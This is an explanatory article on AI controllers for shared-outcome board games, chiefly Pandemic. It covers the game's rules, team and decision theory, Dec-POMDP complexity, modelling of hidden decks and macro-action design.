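# Cooperative board games played by AI, with one controller for every player

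## Board games that everyone wins or loses together

In a shared-outcome board game, all players win together or all lose together. The opposition comes from the rules and from chance, usually a shuffled deck or dice that make the players' position worse every round until they reach a fixed goal or run out of time. Hobbyists call these games cooperative, or co-op. The term "shared-outcome" avoids confusion with game theory, where a "cooperative game" is one whose players can make binding agreements with each other.

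Cooperative board games existed for decades before they became popular. Jim Deacove, a teacher, published a game called Together in 1971 and a year later founded a company in Ontario that made only cooperative games. Reiner Knizia's Lord of the Rings (2000) influenced several later designs, and Matt Leacock's Pandemic, in which a team of medical specialists tries to cure four diseases, followed in 2008. BoardGameWire's *Solo play is now one of board gaming’s defining mechanisms* (2026) describes an academic analysis of more than 104,000 titles listed on BoardGameGeek, a large online database of board games. Cooperative play appeared in 2.9% of the listings from the 2010s, or about 1,100 games, and in 3.7% of those from 2020 to 2025. It had never ranked among the ten most common mechanisms in the eight decades before 2010.

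### What falls outside the definition

Many games involve cooperation without giving every player the same result. Bridge partners share a score but compete against another pair. Codenames, a word-guessing game, also has two opposing teams. In Scotland Yard, all but one of the players work together to catch the last one. Battlestar Galactica has secret traitors, who win if the other players lose.

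Dead of Winter falls just outside the definition because two people can finish the same game with different results. Its players are survivors of a zombie apocalypse with a common goal, but each also has a personal objective and must meet both to win. A survivor may therefore have reason to withhold something the group needs, which changes what a program would have to do. In *Playing Against the Board*, the games researchers Sfikas and Liapis (2021) describe the game as a better fit for several agents with their own goals than for one program that plans for everybody.

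They also describe Hanabi, a card game about fireworks, as a competitive game for teams, which appears to be a mistake. Hanabi's players build one display together and have no other team to beat. They receive a single score, which is a shared outcome even if the rules don't clearly separate winning from losing.

### Four design patterns

Sfikas and Liapis list four patterns that many of these games share. Players take specialised roles. A heavily random threat, driven by cards or dice, keeps adding complications. The players race against time. They must repeatedly choose between actions that contain the present danger and actions that lead to victory.

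The last pattern largely follows from the two before it. Because the threat worsens and turns are limited, players can't use the same action both to stay safe and to get closer to winning. With unlimited time, they could clear up every threat before pursuing the goal, and if the threat stayed constant, they could ignore it up to some known point.

Forbidden Island, a family game from 2010, has all four on a small scale. *Collaborative Agent Gameplay in the Pandemic Board Game* (Sfikas and Liapis, 2020) describes a board made of terrain tiles and a shuffled deck that determines which tile floods next. A flooded tile can later vanish for good. Players must collect artefacts scattered over the island, but they also need ground to walk on, so they repeatedly choose between saving a tile and going for an artefact. Some roles let a player move more freely, and others let a player ignore a condition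 that binds everyone else.

A chess program has to plan for an opponent who will look for its worst weakness. A controller facing a shuffled deck instead has to weigh outcomes by how likely they are, because always preparing for the most damaging card would waste most of its turns on disasters that never came. Sfikas and Liapis identify three difficulties: balancing damage control against the longer plan, making good use of the different roles, and anticipating both the best and the worst effects the coming cards could have.

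### The rules of Pandemic

The board is a map of 48 cities joined by lines. There are twelve cities in each of four colours, and each colour stands for a disease. Small cubes mark how badly a disease has hit a city. The supply holds 24 cubes of each colour.

To set up, the players shuffle the 48 infection cards, one for each city, and turn over nine. The first three cities receive three cubes each, the next three receive two and the last three receive one, so the game begins with 18 cubes on the map. Every pawn starts in Atlanta, which has the first research station. The players then deal starting hands from a separate deck of 48 city cards. Each player gets four cards in a two-player game, three in a three-player game and two in a four-player game. They divide the remaining city cards into equal piles, using four piles for an easy game, five for a medium one and six for a hard one. They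 shuffle one epidemic card into each pile and stack the piles to form the player deck. The epidemics therefore arrive at fairly even intervals, though the players don't know on which turns.

Play then goes round the table in a fixed order. A turn has three parts:

1. The player takes up to four actions.
2. The player draws two cards from the player deck, and discards any above a limit of seven.
3. The player turns over infection cards, two at first and more later, and adds a cube to each city they name.

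Four of the eight kinds of action move the pawn. A player can follow a line to a neighbouring city, travel between two research stations, discard a city card to fly to the city it names, or discard the card of the city where the pawn stands to fly anywhere. The other four are removing one cube from the current city, discarding that city's card to build a research station there, passing a card to or from another player, and curing a disease. Two players can pass a card only if both pawns are in the city it names. To cure a disease, a player must be at a research station and discard five cards of the disease's colour. Each role relaxes some of these rules for one player.

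Players therefore use city cards for flights and stations as well as for cures, and a quick trip across the world may use up a card the team needs later. It is also hard for one player to collect enough cards of the same colour. With four players, the twelve cards of a colour average three per hand, and a cure normally takes five from a single hand. Unless one player happens to draw enough, two players have to meet in the right city to pass cards. With two players, the average is six per hand.

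A city holds at most three cubes of one colour. If an infection would add a fourth, the city has an outbreak instead. The players advance the outbreak counter and put one cube of that colour on every neighbouring city. Any neighbour that already has three also has an outbreak, so a single card can cause a chain of outbreaks.

When a player draws an epidemic card, three things happen before the ordinary infections of that turn:

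1. The infection rate may rise. Players turn over two infection cards a turn at the start, three from the third epidemic and four from the fifth.
2. The player takes the bottom card of the infection deck, puts three cubes on that city and discards the card.
3. The player shuffles the whole infection discard pile and puts it back on top of the infection deck.

(These rates come from the 2021 paper. The 2020 paper has both increases one epidemic later, which does not match the track on the printed board, and anyone who programmed the game from it would get a slightly gentler Pandemic.)

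The third step gives the game much of its character by making infections partly predictable. Suppose the first epidemic comes on the third turn. The discard pile then holds fourteen cards: nine from the set-up, four from the first two turns and one from the bottom of the deck. The players shuffle these and put them back on top. In the infections that follow immediately, each of the fourteen cities has a one-in-seven chance of coming up, and the other 34 have none. One of the fourteen has just received three cubes, so it has a one-in-seven chance of breaking out before the next player can do anything about it. Players who have paid attention know which cities are in danger over the next several turns, but not in what order. Sfikas and Liapis call the game "readable" for this reason. A planner can use this information, which it would not have if every draw came from a freshly shuffled deck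 of 48.

The players win in one way only, by curing all four diseases. They need not clear the cubes off the map. They lose as soon as any of these happens:

- the outbreak counter reaches eight;
- they have to place a cube of some colour and the supply has none left;
- a player has to draw from the player deck and it has too few cards.

The last of these limits how long the game can last. In an easy four-player game without event cards (single-use cards that the full game mixes into the player deck), 40 city cards and four epidemics remain after the deal. At two cards a turn they last 22 turns, and the player who takes the 23rd can still use four actions but then has nothing to draw. Each player therefore gets five or six turns. A team that uses all of them to fight infections will lose when the cards run out, even if it keeps the infections under control.

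Sfikas and Liapis programmed a smaller version of *Pandemic* than the one sold in shops, and their results are for that version. The publisher, Z-Man Games, lists seven role cards and five event cards on its page for the game. Sfikas and Liapis kept four roles and left out the event cards, which players may use outside their own turns.

### How four other games differ

Forbidden Island differs from Pandemic mainly in that the board shrinks, so the players lose places to stand as well as time. In Spirit Island, the players are spirits who defend an island against colonists. Each spirit has its own powers, and the players choose their powers at the same time. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The Crew is a trick-taking game in which particular players must win particular cards, and the rules restrict what players may reveal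 about their hands.

The four patterns fit Hanabi and The Crew loosely. Neither game depends on specialised roles, and both are difficult mostly because of what players cannot tell one another. In Pandemic, players can keep their hands face up on the table, and only the cards in the decks are hidden.

### Seats, controllers and win rates

A seat is one player's position in the game, with its own pawn, cards, role and turns. A four-player game of Pandemic has four seats, no matter how many people fill them. A controller is a single program that chooses the moves of every seat. Sfikas and Liapis built such a controller. It makes one plan for the coming turns of all the players, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

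To plan, a controller needs to try out moves without making them. It does this with a forward model, a simulator that takes a game state and a move and returns a possible next state. A chess move has only one possible next state, but the same four actions in Pandemic can lead to a quiet turn or a chain of outbreaks, depending on the cards. The controller therefore runs the simulator several times on the same plan, with the unseen cards in different orders.

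The usual measure of success is the win rate, the share of games the controller wins, which means little without the test conditions. In 2021 Sfikas and Liapis reported that one version of their controller won 40.6% of its games from ten chosen starting positions, but 19.7% of random four-player games at the same easy setting. The ten positions were not typical, because Sfikas and Liapis had picked them from the thousand, out of ten thousand, on which a simpler program did best. On the hard setting the controller won about 1% of four-player games and 6% of two-player games. These results are for one method, which mostly had about half a second per decision, and later programs could do better.

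People also play several seats at once. Z-Man Games lists Pandemic as a game for two to four players, so a person who wants to play it alone has to take at least two seats, which hobbyists call playing two-handed. Demand for solo play is considerable. According to BoardGameWire, it was the third most common component of games released between 2020 and 2025, behind dice rolling and hand management. The reviewer at the cooperative-games blog Co-op Gestalt (2017) proposed a law that every cooperative board game should have a solo mode, even if it is only an instruction to play two positions.

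Convenience is part of the reason. Co-op Gestalt discussed another game whose official solo mode came with about a page of exceptions, and recommended ignoring them at first and playing two characters under the ordinary rules, because there was less to learn and it was better practice for teaching the game to friends. The number of seats also affects how hard the game is. Sfikas and Liapis found that their controller won more often with fewer players. They expected this because there are fewer partners to coordinate with and the board changes less between a player's turns. Pandemic is probably also easier for a person playing two seats alone than for a person playing four.

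Running several seats is also different from merging them into one. Z-Man Games' *The Lord of the Rings* describes The Lord of the Rings: Fate of the Fellowship, a more complicated descendant of Pandemic by the same designer, as a game for one to five players who control two characters each. The official solo mode gives one person five characters but only one hand, with the usual limit of seven cards. The reviewer in Co-op Gestalt's *An Epic Struggle! A Review of Lord of the Rings* (2025) disliked the first five solo games and kept running out of cards, because all five characters drew on the same hand. The reviewer then played two ordinary seats, which gave two hands and more freedom in dividing the actions among the characters, and found the game fun. This is one person's experience over seven games, but it is fairly clear that the separate hands made the difference, since the same person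 made the decisions throughout.

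## When a team can be treated as a single player

A cooperative team can be treated as a single player if its members share one result and every seat knows the same things when it has to move. A program that moves every pawn in Pandemic is therefore playing a one-player game. This doesn't hold for Hanabi, because its players share one result but know different things.

### Common payoffs and the theory of teams

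In game theory, a common-payoff game is one in which every player receives the same payoff. In Pandemic, the payoff can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and each player's average payoff is then the team's probability of winning. Nobody can gain at another player's expense, so the players have nothing to bargain over and no reason to lie.

Players who share a goal may still have trouble acting well together, and economists began to study that problem on its own in the 1950s. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, set out to analyse organisations scientifically, starting with the simplest kind he could think of, which he called a team. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with him, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. The definition includes common beliefs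 because two players who both want to win can still disagree about the best move if they disagree about the odds of the next card.

*Roy Radner and incentive theory* (Maskin, 2001) gives a simple formal model of a team. Chance picks a state of the world θ with a known probability p(θ). Each member i receives a signal sᵢ, which rules out some of the states, and chooses an action aᵢ. The team's payoff u depends on everybody's actions and on θ. If the members can pool their signals at no cost, they choose the actions with the highest expected payoff given all the signals. If they can't pool them, each action can depend only on that member's own signal, and the team has to agree in advance on a set of rules, one for each member, that work well together. Much of team theory concerns cases in between, where members can communicate at a cost.

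Maskin's model has a single round. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (2025) deals with static teams, in which no member's information depends on what the others have done. It calls all other teams dynamic. Teams in board games are dynamic, since a hint in Hanabi, for example, changes what the next player knows.

### Reducing Pandemic to one player

Suppose that the players of Pandemic keep their hands face up and see every move. The reduction then takes four steps.

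1. Write down everything the players know that bears on the rest of the game: the pawns, cubes, stations, hands and counters, and what past play has revealed about the cards left in each deck. Add whose turn it is and how many actions that player has left. Call the whole description x.
2. Every seat knows x, and exactly one seat moves at x. A joint policy, which is a rule for what every seat does in every situation, therefore amounts to one move for each x. One person moving all the pawns would choose from exactly the same rules.
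3. The cards don't depend on who carries out a rule. The chance of winning is the same whether four people follow it or one person does, and each of the four receives the payoff that the one person would.
4. The best rule for one person is therefore the best rule for the team, and a program with enough time could calculate it backwards from the end of the game.

In symbols, let V(x) be the highest probability of winning that any rule can achieve from x. It is 1 if the team has just won and 0 if it has just lost. Otherwise

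V(x) = maxₐ Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′)

Here a ranges over the moves available to the player whose turn it is, and P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that move a leads from x to x′. This is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of one agent making a series of decisions under uncertainty. The shuffled decks affect the model only through P.

The program must include whose turn it is in x, because two positions with the same map and hands can have different chances of winning. Suppose a city has three cubes and its infection card is due soon. If the medic (a role that clears all the cubes of one colour from a city in a single action) is in a neighbouring city and moves next, the city is fairly safe. If the medic moves last, the city may have an outbreak first.

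The team can still be treated as a single player when the order of the decks is hidden, because every player is equally ignorant of it. The unseen cards work like future dice rolls. Step 2 would fail if one player had peeked at the top card and could not tell the others, because only that player could follow a rule that depended on the card.

*Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information*, by Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, covers a class of games that includes the card play of bridge. In these games, a team can count as one agent if its members all have the same information and every action is public. The declarer in bridge plays both their own cards and their partner's, which lie face up on the table, so the two seats count as one player. The two defenders also share a result, but they don't meet the condition because neither can see the other's hand.

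A team whose members hold separate information can still be treated as a single player if the rules let them share it all by talking. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that when messages are free, instant and reliable, a team can do no better than to share every observation. Their proof compares a team that shares everything with one that shares less. A member who hears everything can work out what they would have known in the second team and act as they would have there, so the extra information can't lower the best achievable result. Once everything is shared, the team faces a single agent's problem. Messages aren't entirely free for people, because listening to everyone describe their cards is tiring, but they are for a program that already holds all the cards in one memory.

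A team whose players move simultaneously can still be treated as a single player, but choosing a move takes more computation. *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and Parr, 2001) treats a whole team as one large MDP in which each action is a combination of everybody's actions. In a game such as Spirit Island, four seats with ten options each would give the controller 10,000 combinations to consider. If the players took turns, it would consider ten options at a time. Four turns still allow 10,000 sequences, but the controller sees the cards revealed after each turn before choosing the next move.

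### Two equilibria and one controller

The best joint policy is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by switching alone. All players share the same payoff, so if one player could gain by switching, the team's chance of winning would also rise, and the original joint policy wouldn't have been the best. This holds even when players don't share information, as in Hanabi. Team theorists call a joint policy person-by-person optimal if no member can improve it alone, and *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) gives the general result that every optimal team strategy has this property.

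The converse is false. Suppose that two seats must each commit to plan A or plan B without seeing the other's choice, and that the team's chance of winning is as follows:

| | Second seat chooses A | Second seat chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First seat chooses A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| First seat chooses B | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The players win with probability 0.6 if both choose A and 0.5 if both choose B. In either case, a player who switches alone cuts the probability to 0.1, so both outcomes are equilibria, although both players would prefer the first. A single controller compares all four combinations and chooses A for both players. If each player instead tosses a fair coin, each combination comes up a quarter of the time, and they win with probability (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.325.

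There is also a third equilibrium, in which each seat chooses A with probability 4/9. Either choice then gives a seat the same chance of winning, about 0.322, so neither seat can gain by changing. The team wins even less often this way than by tossing coins. A player who thinks the partner will choose A with probability below 4/9 does better with B.

Two careful players who know the table would presumably both pick A. They would have more trouble if B were also worth 0.6, because neither could calculate which plan the other had chosen. Real positions in Pandemic often offer several plans of nearly equal value, and two programs with slightly different estimates could rank them differently. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* treats the coordination of individual policies as a separate issue. A single controller can break ties arbitrarily because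 it also makes the matching choice for the other player.

Taking turns helps separately controlled players to coordinate if they can see each other's moves. Once the first player has chosen A, the second does best to choose A too, so a first player who expects this will choose A. But it is still an equilibrium for both players to always choose B, because if the second player will choose B whatever the first does, the first does best to choose B too.

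A single program can get stuck in the same place if it changes only one seat's plan at a time. If it starts from B and B, changing either plan alone lowers the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1, so the search stops at B and B. It has to change both plans together to find 0.6. A controller that holds all the seats can do this, but its designer has to make the search try changing the plans together.

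### When the seats see different things

One program can choose every player's policy without giving each player all the information. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Two partners each see a private random bit, 0 or 1, and then each publicly plays 0 or 1. They win if both play the bit they saw or if both play the opposite. If they agree beforehand to copy their bits, they win every time without either seeing the other's bit. Without an agreement, watching each other does not help, because a played 1 could be a copied 1 or a reversed 0. If each independently picks one of the two methods at random, they win half the time.

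If the first partner must instead name the second partner's bit before the second partner moves, no plan agreed in advance can raise the chance of winning above one half. A program that let the first partner see that bit would always win, but it would be playing a game with different rules.

The standard model for such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, define it for m agents, here m seats, with these parts:

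- a finite set S of states, one of which is the start;
- a set of actions and a set of observations for each seat;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) of moving from state s to state s′ when the seats take actions a¹ to aᵐ;
- the probability O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′) that the seats then observe o¹ to oᵐ;
- one reward R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) for the whole team.

A local policy specifies one seat's action after each sequence of observations that seat could have made. A joint policy consists of one local policy per seat, and the aim is to maximise the expected total reward over T steps. For Hanabi, the state would include everyone's cards, and a seat's observations would include the hints and the other players' cards, but not its own cards. A seat can only wait when it is not its turn. With one seat, the model becomes an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

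A lone player in a POMDP can summarize everything seen so far as a belief, a probability for each possible state, and choose the best move for that belief. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that Dec-POMDPs generally lack such a single estimate. Each player's best move depends on what the other players will do, which depends on what they have seen, and the player doesn't know what that is.

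The difficulty depends on how the seats' choices affect each other, as well as on the number of policies. Suppose that at each of three steps, two seats each receive one of two observations and then choose between two actions. Each seat must prepare for 14 possible sequences of observations, which gives 2¹⁴ local policies and about 268 million joint ones. A single player who saw both streams and chose both actions would face 84 sequences with four combined actions for each, and so would have far more policies. But that player could work backwards and settle each sequence separately. The two seats can't, because changing what one does after a single sequence may change what the other should do after several.

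Bernstein and colleagues proved that, for two or more seats, deciding whether any joint policy for a Dec-POMDP achieves a total reward of at least K is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. Some problems in NEXP are known to have no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the input, so the complete problems, including this one, have none either. In the worst case, solving it most likely takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

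The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two players. The puzzle asks whether given types of tile can cover an enormous square grid so that every pair of neighbouring tiles is compatible. The game picks two positions on the grid at random and shows one to each player. Each player names a tile for their position, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling, for example because neighbouring positions have incompatible tiles or the same position has two different tiles. The players can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole grid. If they could see each other's positions, they would need to find only two tiles that fit, rather than solve the whole puzzle.

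The table compares this case with the two in which the players share what they know. The third row comes from Bernstein and colleagues, who also report the earlier single-agent results that the first two rows are based on. Pynadath and Tambe extend those results to teams.

| What the seats observe | Matching model | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Every seat sees the full state | MDP | P-complete |
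| Part of the state is hidden, but all seats have the same observations | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Each seat has its own observations and can't share them freely | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete for two or more seats |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and its complete problems probably have no polynomial-time algorithm. All three results assume a finite horizon. Bernstein and colleagues also require T to be smaller than the number of states. Their input is a complete set of probability and reward tables, with a fixed number of bits for each transition probability and expected reward. Pynadath and Tambe assume that the model uses rational numbers and that team members remember everything. Their result placing teams that pool separate observations in the second row also assumes the free and perfect messages described above. If the pooled observations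 reveal the whole state, the team belongs in the first row.

The complexity of these problems depends on the horizon and can also depend on how the game is written down. With an infinite horizon, POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs are undecidable under several standard measures of reward, so no algorithm can solve every case. Pandemic has a finite horizon because the player deck runs out. Li and colleagues cite a result by Chu and Halpern that finding optimal play is NP-complete for teams with common payoffs and one simultaneous round of moves, after chance has picked the state. NP is a much smaller class than NEXP, but the input in Chu and Halpern's problem lists the possible states and choices, while a Dec-POMDP's tables can compactly describe a vastly larger set of histories.

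*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) covers teams whose observations together reveal the state. Planning for such a team is easier, though still NP-complete, if no member's actions affect another member's part of the world or observations. Few cooperative board games have this structure, because the players act on the same map or draw from the same deck.

Pandemic belongs in the first row if the state is the description x, and in the second if the state includes the actual order of the decks. Neither classification makes the game easy to solve. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the tables, and four possible cube counts in each of 48 cities would alone allow about 8 × 10²⁸ arrangements, ignoring the limit on the supply of cubes. The complexity of Pandemic itself therefore needs a separate analysis.

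### Whether one controller can cooperate

Sfikas and Liapis present collaborative board games as a new kind of challenge for AI, but note that a single agent controls all the players in their Pandemic experiments, so the challenge is not to align the players' goals. One could object that such a program is playing solitaire and that its results have nothing to do with cooperation. They defend the approach by saying that people play in much the same way, by making a plan for everyone and carrying it out. That is a fair description of a group that has agreed on a plan, but it leaves out the work of reaching agreement, which a single controller doesn't have to do. For teams of people and programs, Sfikas and Liapis expect the main difficulty to be an interface through which the AI and the people could explain their plans and persuade each other to follow them.

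Research on cooperative AI gives the objection more weight. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places games on a range from pure common interest to pure conflict and holds that cooperation is possible everywhere except at pure conflict, so shared-outcome games qualify. It also describes cooperation as a mutually beneficial set of actions chosen where a worse set was possible, and two seats that reach 0.6 when they might have ended on 0.1 fit that description. But it treats problems with several principals, meaning people or organisations whose separate preferences all count, as central to the field. It calls the pure common interest between a person and a machine that fully shares their aims an edge case. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the fully cooperative setting as "a particularly easy case" that leaves out bargaining, mistrust,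 deception and the problem of making commitments credible.

A single controller also avoids difficulties that players can have even when they share a goal. Dafoe and colleagues point out that two parties who want the same thing and can exchange unlimited data still need enough common ground to interpret each other's messages. A single controller has no partner to misunderstand, so its win rate measures how well it plans for a team and is no evidence that it could work with a partner it did not control.

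The word "solitaire" is still misleading if it suggests that the team has gone. The controller can't use the medic's actions on the scientist's turn, and it can't cure a disease with five cards divided between two hands. These limits affect results. Sfikas and Liapis's controller won more often with two seats than with four. In both cases, one program made all the decisions and the seats started with eight city cards in total, but the rules divided the cards, roles and turns differently.

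Part of the disagreement is about what a team is. Pynadath and Tambe require only that the members share a common goal and have no private ones. The seats in Pandemic meet that definition regardless of how many controllers move the pawns. Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that other researchers require more, such as a joint commitment or a mutual belief that the goal has been reached, but they treat these as ways to improve performance. Under the stricter definitions, a lone controller has no team because it has no one to make a commitment to.

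In Hanabi and The Crew, even a program that controls every seat must base each seat's moves only on what that seat is allowed to know. The program may write every seat's policy before the game, as Bernstein and colleagues assume. Theorists can still turn the game into a one-player problem by imagining a coordinator who never sees the private cards and uses the common information to choose a rule for each seat. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) rates this method as the most effective of the three main approaches.

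## Modelling the board, the hidden decks and the possible moves

Pandemic needs no such coordinator because all its players know the same things. A program that plays it still needs a record of the position, a forward model to simulate what could happen next, and a way to keep the number of possible moves manageable.

### What the state records

Sfikas and Liapis store the position as a graph of cities, each with its pawns, cubes and any research station. Their program separately stores the players' hands, the outbreak counter, the infection rate, and both decks with their discard piles. A program must also track the roles, which diseases the team has cured, whose turn it is and how many actions that player has left. It can calculate some other quantities when needed, such as the supply of red cubes, which is 24 minus the number on the map.

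The discard piles matter because they show what can no longer happen. If the team hasn't cured a disease and eight of the twelve cards of its colour are in the discard pile, only the scientist can still cure it, because that role needs four cards instead of five. A ninth discard makes the game unwinnable. The infection discard pile also shows which cities the next epidemic will put back on top of the infection deck.

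The program doesn't have to store how the game reached its present position. If two games have the same map, hands and discards, and the players know the same things about the decks, then each outcome has the same probability in both.

*Design and Implementation of TAG* (Gaina, Balla and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework for programming tabletop games and reports measurements of seven games, each played 1,000 times by random players for every possible number of players. Pandemic had the largest state, with an average of 138 components such as cards and counters. About 65% of them were hidden from the player whose turn it was, compared with 92% in Uno. These percentages count all hidden cards alike, although some of Uno's are in opponents' hands and all of Pandemic's are in face-down decks.

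### Why a face-down deck counts as chance

A program can pick each card at random when a player draws it, instead of fixing the deck's order with a shuffle at the start, and still produce the same games with the same probabilities. If a shuffled pile has m cards, all m! orders are equally likely. Each card is on top in (m − 1)! of them, so the top card is any particular card with probability 1/m. After a player turns it over, the same reasoning applies to the other m − 1 cards.

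This works because nobody can act on the order of a hidden deck before seeing the cards. A card in a Hanabi player's hand is different, because the other players can see it and choose their moves accordingly. Their moves reveal something about the card, and a program that replaced the card with a random one would lose that information.

An easy mistake is to leave the deck's real order in the copy of the game the controller uses for simulations. The controller would then plan with knowledge that no player has, and its win rate would be too high. TAG can prevent this by giving each program a copy of the state that hides whatever its player can't see. But the sample settings that Gaina and colleagues print have partial observability switched off, so anyone testing a Pandemic controller with the framework should check that setting first.

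### Reshuffling only what is unknown

The players know quite a lot about both decks, and a forward model that shuffled all the unseen cards together would lose that information. Sfikas and Liapis's program keeps track of what the players know and randomises only the rest before each simulation.

For the player deck, the program records how many cards are left in each of the original piles and whether the pile still contains its epidemic. It then builds a possible deck as follows:

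1. It shuffles together all the city cards left in the deck, because nobody knows which pile any of them is in.
2. It divides them into piles of the right sizes.
3. It shuffles an epidemic card into each pile that should still have one.
4. It stacks the piles in their original order.

Each epidemic adds a new layer of cards to the top of the infection deck. The players know which cards are in each layer but not their order. The program shuffles each layer separately and keeps the layers in the same order.

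An example shows why the piles matter. Suppose 30 player cards are left and each pile began with 13, so two piles are complete and four cards remain from the pile above them. If a player has already drawn that pile's epidemic, none of the next four cards can be an epidemic, and the team has two turns to do something else. The following pile has one epidemic among its 13 cards, so the chance of drawing it on the third turn is 2/13. If the top pile's epidemic is still to come, it must be one of the next four cards, and the next player has an even chance of drawing it.

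With two epidemics left, a simulator that shuffled all 30 cards together would put at least one of them in the next four cards in about 25% of its simulations, when the true probability is zero. A controller that relied on this simulator might spend two turns preparing for an epidemic that couldn't happen.

(Piles of 13 are a simplification. They come from dividing all 48 city cards by four and adding an epidemic to each pile, which ignores the starting hands. In an easy four-player game without event cards, the piles have 11 cards. With 30 cards left, the top pile would have eight, and the team would have four safe turns.)

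The infection deck allows more precise predictions. If the first epidemic comes on the second turn, the players put 12 cards back on top of the deck and immediately turn over two of them, so each of those 12 cities has a 2/12, or 1/6, chance of being drawn. A simulator that shuffled all 48 cards would estimate the chance at 1/24, a quarter of the true value.

If no other epidemic comes, the 12 cards last six turns, and the chance that a given city has been drawn within k turns is k/6. A city that has just received three cubes therefore has a 1/2 chance of an outbreak within three turns, unless somebody treats it. A controller can use this probability to decide whether the city can wait for the medic or a nearer player should go there now.

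After a second epidemic, the deck has three layers. In an easy four-player game, the second epidemic can come as early as the sixth turn. By then the players have turned over eight of the 12 cards in the top layer. They add one from the bottom of the deck, shuffle the nine and put them on top. Below these are the four cards left from the earlier layer, then 35 cards that nobody has seen since the game began. Each of the nine cities on top has a 2/9 chance of coming up in the next infection step, and the other 39 cannot come up.

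*Improving Cooperation Between Human and Computer Players Through Plan Recognition* (Sauma Chacón, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Costa Rica, describes a Pandemic program that uses the same partial knowledge of both decks when it simulates draws. The copies of the state that TAG supplies usually don't include what a player saw earlier, so a program that uses them has to keep its own record of the layers.

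### The size of the search

In Sauma Chacón's Costa Rican program, each action multiplied the number of possibilities by about seven. A turn of four actions has 7⁴, or about 2,400, possible sequences, and five turns have 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶. The program stopped its search after 3,500 positions, which took about ten seconds. At that speed, it would need more than a million years to examine every sequence for five turns.

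The figure of seven applies to a reduced game without event cards and with only four of the seven roles. Sauma Chacón left out some of the other three because they made the search much larger. Gaina and colleagues, whose version includes event cards, found an average of 11.15 available actions, which would give about 15,000 sequences in four actions and 9 × 10²⁰ in twenty. They also report that a player could reach an average of 17.97 different states from a given state, but this is hard to compare with the 11.15. Their average for reachable states is higher than their average for actions even in tic-tac-toe, where each move has only one result, so they must have averaged the two quantities differently.

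These totals count sequences of actions, and many sequences lead to the same position. Removing a red cube and then a blue one has the same result as removing them in the opposite order. A program that recognises repeated positions can save a lot of work.

The cards add far more possibilities than this removes. Two infection cards drawn from a layer of 12 can form 66 different pairs, and two player cards drawn from 30 different city cards can form 435. Even without an epidemic, the draws after a single turn therefore have 28,710 possible outcomes, and the best next move may be different in each. A forward model can sample these outcomes quickly. The TAG version of Pandemic can simulate roughly 100,000 steps a second, though most other games in the framework run about ten times faster.

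### Macro-actions

Most sequences of four actions are pointless. For example, a player can drive back and forth between two cities, or cross half the map and stop one step short of the city that needs help. Macro-actions avoid many of these sequences by treating a journey and the action at the end of it as a single choice, with the program finding the route.

Sfikas and Liapis use five kinds of macro-action:

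- **Treat disease:** go to a city with cubes and remove one.
- **Cure disease:** if the player has enough cards, go to the nearest research station and cure the disease.
- **Build a research station:** go to a city where the player can build and put a station there, without spending the card needed to build it on the way.
- **Share knowledge:** go to the city where two players can exchange a card and make the exchange, or wait there for the other player.
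- **Walk away:** use all the remaining actions to move to another city, with no further purpose.

The player must be able to finish a macro-action with the actions left in the current turn. A player with four actions can treat a city three moves away but not one four moves away. A shorter journey leaves actions for another macro-action.

The program also lets a player spend a city card on a flight only if this doesn't reduce the team's ability to cure a disease, which it measures by the best single hand. If one player has three of the five red cards needed for a cure and another has the other two, the second player can spend a red card on a flight because the best hand still has three. But this leaves the team with only four red cards, which delays the cure.

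It can also rule out a flight that would save the game. Suppose the outbreak counter is at seven, and a player can reach the threatened city only by spending a card from the team's best hand. A person would normally spend the card, because the team might otherwise lose at once. The program can spend such a card only in a walk-away move, which does not end with a treatment. Its planner rarely uses those moves, because it selects them only when no other move is available.

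The macro-actions also often leave out good moves that prepare for a later turn. A player with four red cards may want to wait at a research station for the fifth, but the cure macro-action isn't available until the player has all five. A player may also want to start towards a city that is six moves away, but there is no macro-action for the first half of that journey. Sfikas and Liapis made an exception for card exchanges, where two players most obviously have to plan together, and the program lets a player go somewhere and wait for one.

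Other choices follow fixed rules. The program always sends a player to the nearest research station for a cure, even if a slightly more distant one would leave the player better placed afterwards. It also uses the best-hand measure to decide which cards to discard or exchange, so the planner can't choose differently when the team needs something else.

Sfikas and Liapis describe the result as an almost complete set of the sensible courses of action. This is reasonable for work that a player can finish in one turn, but it overstates how well the set covers longer plans. They also acknowledge that these limits reduce the controller's freedom to find new strategies, and suggest letting it choose which cards to share. Macro-actions are not essential, since Sauma Chacón's program searched through the basic moves instead.

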